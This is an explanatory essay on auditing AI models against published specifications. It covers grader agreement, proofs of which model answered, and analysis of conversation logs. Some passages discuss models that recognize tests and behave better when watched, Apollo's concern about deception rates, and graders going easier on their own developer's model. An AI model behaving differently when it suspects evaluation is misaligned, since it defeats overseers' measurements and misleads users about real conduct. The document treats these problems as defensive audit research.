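The three graders in that study were Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of answers and with Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 agreed with Gemini on 76.8%. The average is about 72%, but some of that agreement is luck. If graders flagged 40% of answers at random, two of them would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

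κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers examined the disputed cases and concluded that most arose from different readings of the specification, not carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one with no false statements. One grader passed it for that reason, while another failed it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy.

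When graders disagree this much, the rule for combining their verdicts can affect the result more than the answers do. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, and in 49.4% if one grader's objection was enough.

### Checking model graders against people

Auditors use model graders because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. To validate a grader, they have people label a sample and compare those labels with the grader's verdicts. The simplest measure, the percentage of verdicts that match, can be misleading. In *TraceDance* (2026), a project that builds tests from real uses of AI agents, people passed 16.7% of answers, so a grader that failed every answer would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time.

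A grader may agree closely with human labelers, even after correction for chance, and still be biased in one direction. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a grader for sycophancy matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 answers, with a kappa of 0.84. But it was more likely than the labelers to call borderline answers sycophantic, which would inflate the measured rate of sycophancy.

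People also disagree with each other, so auditors need to know how often a second person would agree with the first. The coding benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) compared model graders with a reference engineer on individual criteria. The models matched the engineer's verdicts 85–86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did (85%). When the model graders were unanimous, however, both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own, which may have raised all of these figures.

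*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison using three sets of software ratings. The researchers removed each human rater in turn and measured how well that person agreed with the median of the others. Overall, the best model graders from the original studies did worse than the people, and three newer models brought no consistent improvement. Models sometimes appeared to beat people on the most disputed items, but for code summaries, a human rater whose scores were not used to select those items showed the same advantage, so the selection method could explain it. Similar comparisons for specifications would be useful, since a phrase such as "implied intent" leaves at least as much room for dispute as the readability of code.

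Small grading errors can swamp a rare violation. Let r be the true violation rate, s the share of violations the grader catches and f the share of compliant answers it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = r·s + (1 − r)·f

If 1% of answers violate the specification, and a judge flags 90% of violations and 5% of compliant answers, the measured violation rate is 5.85%, and about 85% of the flagged answers actually comply. An auditor who knew both flagging rates exactly could calculate the true violation rate. But estimating the 5% rate from 200 compliant answers leaves a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the true violation rate. For rare violations, people have to read the flagged answers, along with a sample of the others to look for missed violations.

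### When the developer's own model grades

Developers' own studies of adherence rely on their own graders. Guo and Wolfe of OpenAI tested models' adherence to 225 clauses of the Model Spec with 596 prompts, each with a short rubric defining compliance. GPT-5 Thinking scored every answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the researchers did not weight the prompts by importance or real use.

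To check the rubrics, people labeled hypothetical answers to each prompt, and the team investigated every case where the grader's verdict differed from theirs. This makes grading more consistent, but it also means the company decides in advance how to read unclear clauses. An auditor can grade the same answers with and without the rubric. If the verdict changes, the published specification may not convey what OpenAI intends.

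Anthropic has tested adherence to its constitution in a similar way. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model held about 1,000 conversations on 40 subjects where the constitution gives distinctive guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each conversation from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. Anthropic acknowledged that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution.

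Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) tests whether graders favor Claude. Graders scored the same records of bad behavior twice, once labeled as Claude's and once as another model's. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when the records were labeled as Claude's. This bias is small, but the experiment measures only the effect of the label. If the grader and the tested model share a blind spot, the grader will overlook the fault under either label.

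Using graders from several developers helps. Ahmed and colleagues got similar results when they averaged the verdicts of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. In *TraceDance*, excluding each model's verdicts on itself did not change its rank. Neither result rules out an error shared by all the graders, so auditors still need people to check a sample.

### Violation, ambiguity and silence

A grader that can answer only "pass" or "fail" will hide defects in the specification. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's test for political bias, in which a model applies terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". People from different political traditions disagree about what those terms cover, but the grader returns a single score. Auditors can avoid this by asking several graders to name the clause behind each verdict, then having people review the cases where the graders differ.

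If the graders agree on which clause the answer violates, and no other clause of equal or higher authority supports the answer, the model has broken a clear rule. The haiku bot would break one by writing three haiku. The developer then has to correct the model or explain the failure.

If graders rely on conflicting clauses, or read the same words in different but defensible ways, the auditor should report an ambiguity. The missing colon is an example. Failing the model would be unfair, but passing it without comment would be unfair to users, who can't tell from the specification which answer to expect. The developer should revise the specification.

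Sometimes no clause in the specification distinguishes a good answer from a poor one. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for instructions on building self-defense tools. All of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The graders passed them all, and the specification did not address the difference. Human examiners face the same problem. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three models marked Thai bar exam essays. In one case all six noticed that the candidate had not named a citation, but the marking rules did not cover this. One examiner marked strictly, two gave a high mark, and the models gave marks in between. An auditor who finds such a gap can criticize the specification but can't say that the model violated it.

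Auditors should report a separate total for each of these categories. If 30 of 1,000 answers break a clear rule and 120 are ambiguous, the violation rate could be reported as 3% or 15%, depending on how the auditor counts the ambiguous answers. Chan also warns that pressure to demonstrate adherence may lead developers to write vaguer specifications or omit rules that are difficult for their models to follow. Separate totals counter this risk because vaguer wording would reduce the number of clear violations but increase the number of ambiguous answers, and omitting rules would increase the number of answers on which the specification is silent.

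## Query access and proof of which model answered

An auditor's findings apply to the model that produced the answers, but an auditor with an ordinary account can't be sure which model that was. This uncertainty is acceptable for some audits. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's customer service chatbot, only by sending messages and reading replies. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritized dialects of English, and typos widened the gap. Any customer could repeat the test, but one who got a different result couldn't tell whether the first finding was wrong or Amazon had changed Rufus in the meantime.

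### What an auditor's interface needs

Companies keep their most advanced models behind interfaces, partly for commercial reasons and partly to prevent misuse. Bucknall and Trager observed in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) that this makes it hard to give outsiders enough access for safety research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) draws on their work to conclude that current APIs lack the depth and flexibility outside evaluators need.

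*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access into three levels. The lowest allows queries and provides little background information, the middle adds partial views such as token probabilities, and the highest gives access to the model's internals. The paper covers tests of the worst a model could do, for which evaluators may want a version without safety filters or refusals. An audit against a specification should start from the product as users get it, so its access needs are slightly different.

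Without fixed snapshots of a model, nobody can repeat a test. When Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's behavior had reversed within two months, they were querying "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI offers for evaluating the model used on its website. The company can change which model such a name refers to. Auditors need the version that changes to see what users currently receive, but they also need dated snapshots that stay available after the company replaces them.

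Auditors also need the production system prompt and settings. Charnock and colleagues put the system prompt in their lowest tier of disclosure and sampling settings in the middle one. With both, an auditor can rebuild the product's configuration through the API and remove one part at a time. If the model stops refusing a request when the auditor removes the system prompt, the company's instructions probably caused the refusal.

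Auditors need fewer queries when they can see token probabilities. If a model gives a next token a probability of 0.1%, an auditor who can read that number needs one request, while one who has to estimate it by counting answers needs thousands. Companies have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's architecture.

Query limits matter because auditors need many answers to rule out rare violations. Wang, Baumann and colleagues kept to 150 queries every three hours on chat websites. At that pace, collecting the three million answers needed to put an upper bound of one in a million on the violation rate would take almost seven years. Auditors often have little time as well. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report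 that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Permission to test

To test whether a chatbot refuses to help with a crime, an auditor has to ask it for that help many times, in many wordings. The company's software can't easily distinguish the auditor's account from a criminal's, and may suspend it.

Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that AI companies adopt "safe harbor" policies and fast-track appeals for researchers. A safe harbor is a published promise not to punish people who test in good faith and disclose what they find responsibly. It should cover suspensions as well as lawsuits, since losing the account also ends an audit. If the company decides what counts as good faith, it can favor friendly researchers, which was the complaint about Meta's academic partnerships. Mozilla also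 recommends that policymakers create an access program with an independent mediator, so that the company would not make that decision.

But official approval can reveal which requests come from auditors, which lets a company give them a better model than everyone else. Auditors can guard against this by sending a random part of each test from ordinary accounts and comparing the results. The safe harbor would have to protect those accounts too, even though the company would learn only afterward that they belonged to auditors.

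### How the model can change

Most reasons for serving a different model are mundane. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company can save money without telling users. It can switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights with fewer digits (quantization), skip some of the model's layers, shorten the reasoning, or return a stored answer to a similar question. Song notes that users can't detect any of these from the text alone when they occur at low rates. Such savings can affect compliance. For example, Perplexity's compressed model still refused political topics that the full version answered.

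Other changes are accidents or sabotage. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

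Auditors have five main ways to check what a service is running:

| Check | What it requires | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | Ordinary queries and a trusted reference | No detectable difference on the prompts tested |
| Tracking token probabilities | A service that returns them | No detectable change since the last check |
| Recomputing answers | The weights, full prompts and random seeds | The sampled answers fit the stated model and settings |
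| Hardware attestation | Special chips and the company's cooperation | A genuine chip loaded the stated software and weights |
| Cryptographic proof | A proof from the company for each answer | The committed model yields this answer to this prompt |

### Comparing outputs

If two services run the same model with the same settings, their answers should vary in the same way. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, collecting several answers to each prompt from both. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Then

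distance = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 8. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 8, whereas for identical models it would be about zero. To test whether a distance of 8 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 8 or more, the two sources probably differ.

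In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of attempts. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 endpoints (addresses where companies offer a particular model) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

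The test works despite random sampling because it compares whole distributions of outputs. Auditors must still decide which differences are acceptable. Gao and colleagues passed any endpoint that matched the model at either of two common levels of numerical precision. A failed test doesn't show what the provider changed or whether the change did harm. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two services' output distributions was only moderately correlated with the difference in their accuracy.

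The harder requirement is a trusted reference to compare against. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but OpenAI has not released GPT-5's. For resellers, the developer's own API can serve as the reference. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes such a check, which needs at most a few hundred tokens of output. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to "shadow" APIs, which claim to resell access to well-known models. On science and mathematics questions, the test distinguished one shadow API's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" outputs from those of the official models. The study also cautions that passing the test doesn't certify that an API serves the model it claims to, since the result covers only the samples tested.

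None of this catches a developer that substitutes a model in all its services at once. An outsider can compare those services only with each other or with how they behaved in the past.

### Tracking token probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model over time. They send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Almost any change to a model affects all its weights, so it usually shifts these log-probabilities, even when the change has nothing to do with "x".

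Rounding differences between batches also move the numbers when nothing has changed, so the researchers average each token's log-probability over many requests and compare the averages from two periods:

S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

In experiments on five small open models, this method usually detected even a single step of additional training. The researchers estimate that checking a service every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

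They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, and reported a change only when S was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, with none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open models, whose users might reasonably expect stability. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details. The 37 changes therefore remain unexplained, and some may have come from new hardware. An auditor can still treat a shift as a reason to repeat the more expensive tests.

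The method depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. A provider could recognize the test prompt, the letter "x", and return stored log-probabilities, though auditors can make that harder by varying the prompt. Providers can also change the terms of access, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

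### Recomputing answers

Someone who has the model's weights can check individual answers. Rerunning the prompt isn't enough, because the software picks tokens at random, but Karvonen and colleagues use the way it picks them. Most modern software adds a random number to each candidate token's score and takes the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence.

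Suppose the model scores "Canberra" at 5.0 and "Sydney" at 2.0, which at a temperature of 1 gives Canberra a probability of about 95%. If the random numbers added to these scores are 0.3 and 3.6, the totals are 5.3 and 5.6, so the model chooses Sydney. A verifier with the same weights, prompt and seed will get Sydney as well. If the company reported "Canberra", the verifier would find its total 0.3 below Sydney's. Rounding changes the scores slightly, so it alters the choice only when two totals are almost equal. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

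The verifier averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on approved hardware. This method detected a model quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It adds no overhead for the company, and the verifier can process a finished answer several times faster than the model generated it. Small changes are harder to detect when the approved hardware varies. With two types of chip in use, a temperature of 1.1 was hard to tell from 1.0 on one of the models tested.

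The company must not choose the seed freely, or it could try seeds until it got an answer it liked. For a closed model, the verifier must also be someone the company trusts with its weights and users' full prompts, perhaps an inspector on the company's premises. For an open model, anyone can do the check, and at temperature zero no seed is needed. Companies can also supply compressed fingerprints of the model's activations, but these show only that the model could have processed a text, not that the model wrote it.

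### Hardware attestation

Some chips can compute a short code from the software and weights they have loaded and sign it with a key built in by the manufacturer. To confirm which model is running, the auditor checks the signature and compares the code with the one for the approved model. This works even if the model gives different outputs for the same input, because the signature covers the program, not its output. It adds little to the chip's ordinary work, far less than a cryptographic proof would.

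Auditors then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company. Song points out that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to physical snooping. It also works only on certain processors, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are not among them. Each answer has to come with evidence of which machine produced it, because a signature from one machine doesn't cover a request that the company sent to another.

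### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust either company. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. For each answer, the developer can produce a proof that the committed model turns the user's prompt into that answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Auditors could run their tests on the committed model, and users could later confirm that the same model had answered them.

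Until recently, proving which model produced an answer took too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that an earlier system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a far faster system that the company released as open source. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that it handles a version of Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion weights, at about 111 tokens per second on a single processor. Song reports that proving a text takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model would normally take to read it.

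Solberg's system, Sable, proves a whole answer, including the random choice of each token. Proving a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents, which is too much for every conversation but not for an audit. If a company had substituted another model in 1% of its answers, an auditor who demanded proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution, at a cost of about $19. Sable suits only open models because its proofs leak information, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, and it doesn't check random sampling.

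Both systems eliminate nondeterminism by replacing the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number calculations that always give the same result. The proof therefore concerns a slightly different model. On a standard collection of text, the most likely next token in Sable's version matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. With two other models, Sable's versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on knowledge and mathematics tests. A company that wants to prove which model answered has to serve the whole-number version to users, and the auditor should test that version too, because a compliance rate measured on the original may not apply to it.

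Song objects that companies won't serve such a substitute, and proposes checking random parts of the ordinary calculation while allowing for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. So far Song has produced full proofs only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further in trading certainty for speed. It cuts the proving time for a seven-billion-weight model from 388 seconds to a few thousandths of a second, but relies on the assumption that a different model's internal values would be detectably different.

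### Models that recognize a test

Even if all five checks succeed, the audit could still be misleading, because the same model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Platforms can also detect test accounts, for example because they connect from a data center or click faster than a person could, and then block them or show them something else. But this usually depends on separate software that the company chose to build, and researchers can evade it by using real people's devices and accounts. A language model can recognize a test from the prompt itself, so changing the account makes no difference. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

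In the OpenAI study of simulated deployments, GPT-5.2 correctly identified nearly all the conventional tests it was shown. That result shows what the model can do when asked, not how often it notices a test unprompted. The effect on an audit depends on the second number. If a model notices a share q of the tests, violates a rule at rate a when it notices and at rate b when it doesn't, then

measured rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b

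Suppose a model shows the behavior being audited in 0.1% of its responses when it suspects a test and in 1% when it doesn't, and that ordinary users almost never make it suspect one. If it suspects a test in a quarter of the auditor's prompts, the audit will report a rate of 0.78%, while the rate for ordinary users is about 1%. If it suspects a test in 99% of them, the audit will report 0.11%.

Auditors can look for this effect by sending the same request in two forms, one written like an exam question and one like an ordinary message. A difference in compliance would show that the form matters, though not necessarily that the model suspected a test. Equal compliance would be only mildly reassuring, since the model might have recognized both as tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full transcripts of a company's internal tests would also help evaluators tell whether a model behaved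 well only because it knew it was being tested.

### Rates in real use

An auditor with a verified snapshot and unlimited queries would still learn only how the model answers particular prompts, not how often users send them. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, but for evidence of its overall use, Kirgis and colleagues could cite only a few reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, which outside evaluators "must take at face value". An auditor would need the companies' conversation logs to check such reports.

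## Access to conversation logs

A company's conversation logs can show how often people send a given prompt, uses of the model that nobody thought to test, and how the model behaves when there is no test for it to detect.

Anthropic used Clio, its tool for summarizing large numbers of conversations, to find a use of Claude it had not foreseen. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so an auditor who read only one would have seen nothing wrong. The pattern led Anthropic to a coordinated network of accounts, which it banned.

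Logs do not show what happened after the chat. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for an email demanding an overdue payment. The log would look the same whether the user was running a scam or trying to get through an awkward exchange with an associate.

### From stored chats to published totals

Log analysis can cover only the chats a company has kept. Companies keep chats for different periods, and some business customers have "zero retention" agreements under which the company stores nothing. Users can also delete their chats. If they delete harmful chats more often than other conversations, the logs will understate the harm, just as donated histories can.

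Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans and left out business customers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, also covers only consumer plans, so neither study provides much evidence about models that work inside companies' own software. (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of donated chats is also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*.) The working paper's sample ran from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Empirical Economics of AI. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives its size as 1.5 million conversations, but the HBS AI Institute gives about 1.1 million.

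Software then removes personal details and sorts what remains. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), language models in the ChatGPT study classified each message using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no person read any of them. The researchers had to check their classifiers on WildChat, the public collection of donated chats, because they could read the conversations there. This check measures the classifiers' accuracy only on WildChat, whose users are unusual.

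The ChatGPT study sorted messages into categories chosen in advance. Clio can also find categories that nobody chose:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then puts answers with similar numbers into the same group, or cluster.
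3. The software discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A second model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and short description.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues gave it 19,476 invented conversations on known topics. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions.

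Nobody reads the conversations when Anthropic uses Clio for research. Its safety team, however, runs Clio without the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A small number of authorized employees may then read conversations flagged as violations. The privacy layers therefore mainly restrict what Anthropic's researchers and outsiders see.

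Anthropic has also used Clio to look for mistakes in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But Anthropic compared the classifiers with another Claude model's ratings, which it treated as correct, so it could not find errors that the classifiers and that model shared.

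The final step is to release totals. Clio's published results leave out small clusters, which protects the people in them but also hides rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behavior is absent. A report from Clio therefore can't show that a model has never done something its specification forbids.

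### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

The best-known prevalence figures for a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

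Only OpenAI could have produced these figures, and outsiders cannot check them because the announcement does not include the detailed guides that define what counts as a sign of suicidal intent, the sample, or the error rates of the software that searched it. OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that could change materially as its methods improve.

Readers can also learn more from the figures about users than about ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that an updated model gave 65% fewer answers that fell short of its rules on suicide and self-harm, but it did not publish the rate in real use before or after the update. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The model complied in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations, but OpenAI had chosen difficult ones and warned that the error rate was not typical of real use. An auditor with query access could run a similar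 test, but would need the logs to find out how many of the 1.2 million people received a bad answer.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

OpenAI compares its measurement problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. An auditor searching 20 million conversations for something similarly rare would have the same problem, even with a classifier that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations.

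| How common the behavior is | Real cases | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200,000 | 180,000 | 19,800 | 90% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 19,990 | 31% |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 18 | 20,000 | 0.09% |

Every row uses the same classifier. It works well for a common behavior, but for a one-in-a-million behavior it produces about 1,100 false alarms for every real case. One person spending two minutes on each flagged conversation would need about four months to read them all. A random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations would contain, on average, fewer than one real case.

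A second classifier can narrow the search. If it also catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 16 real cases and 200 false alarms will remain, which a person can read in a day. But these figures hold only if the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, and if one language model mistakes a crime story for a real case, another may well do the same. Reading conversations at random is also very unlikely to turn up the real cases that the classifiers missed, because they are scattered among nearly 20 million others.

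Even with a perfect classifier, an auditor who finds 20 cases in 20 million conversations can estimate the underlying rate only roughly, because 20 is a small count. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 per million.

OpenAI's figure of 0.05% of messages is so low that small classification errors can greatly distort it. If OpenAI's classifier catches 80% of the messages it should and wrongly flags 0.02% of the others, a measured rate of 0.05% means a true rate of about 0.04%. If it instead wrongly flags 0.04% of the others, the true rate is only about 0.01%. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it does not say so in its announcement.

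### The ChatGPT logs in the copyright case

Some outsiders have obtained ChatGPT conversations through a lawsuit. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organizations and authors have brought related claims. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on their work without permission. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce articles, and says that people don't use ChatGPT that way. The logs might show how often people do, which the newspaper's own tests can't.

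OpenAI says the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. The plaintiffs also obtained an order requiring OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. That continuing duty ended in October 2025 with the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

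National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) traces the main dispute. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI, which held tens of billions, offered 20 million with personal details removed. The plaintiffs accepted, but kept the option of asking for more. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. The next day the plaintiffs asked the court to order OpenAI to hand over all 20 million.

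Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to turn over 20 million chat logs on 7 November 2025. She reasoned that even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' works could matter, because OpenAI's fair use defense depends partly on how people use ChatGPT in general. OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. He found no legal authority that required her to choose the least burdensome method of discovery. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under that deferential standard, he did not have to decide whether he would have ruled the same way.

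The rejected offer matters to auditors because companies are likely to make them similar offers. A search finds only text that matches its terms. If ChatGPT had paraphrased an article, a search for the article's exact sentences would miss the paraphrase, and the plaintiffs could not have discovered this without the conversations that the search left out. According to the National Law Review, when one party controls the search tools and matching rules, the other cannot check whether the results are complete or test another hypothesis.

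OpenAI objected that the order invaded the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. Wang accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere, but thought three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of personal details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the material. OpenAI had also cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein replied that ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily and that nobody disputed the company's right to keep them. OpenAI has since complied, under controls meant to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant conversations.

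On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. They could therefore show what users received without the filter. Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes the logs as recently discovered and reports that the parties would discuss privacy protections in a confidential conference. Wang postponed deciding whether to penalize OpenAI.

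The case was ongoing in October 2026. According to OpenAI, the court dismissed further claims in August, and the plaintiffs withdrew a study in October after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. OpenAI's account does not mention the 88 million logs.

A sample of 20 million logs is large enough to answer most questions about prevalence, if OpenAI drew it at random. If a perfect search found no copied articles in it, the 3/n rule would put the rate below 0.15 per million, or up to 4,500 copies among 30 billion logs. But the plaintiffs are looking for evidence of copyright infringement, and the protective order limits how they can use anything else they see. The public may therefore learn how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles, but not how often it gave dangerous medical advice in the same sample.

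### Outside questions answered by the company

Anthropic has tried letting researchers ask their own questions about conversations without seeing them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each team wrote questions, and Anthropic used Clio (now called Anthropic Insights) to run them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams received only totals and descriptions of conversation clusters. They could publish unflattering findings, but Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people misuse Claude.

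The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, such as those that affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves. Researchers could not have learned how often people bring these tasks to AI by testing it with invented prompts.

Questions about the model's conduct are better suited to an audit against a specification. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" But it also notes that the published accuracy figures come from questions about topics, and that the study did not validate the tool on judgments of the model's behavior. If a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The tool's instructions also favor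 descriptions of harm, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead.

The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Researchers who can't read the conversations have trouble noticing such errors. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had distorted the results. It also altered or removed clusters that described how users had evaded Claude's safeguards. These clusters covered less than 5% of the conversations in each study, but an auditor would need them to assess how well the safeguards work.

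### Three investigators at OpenAI

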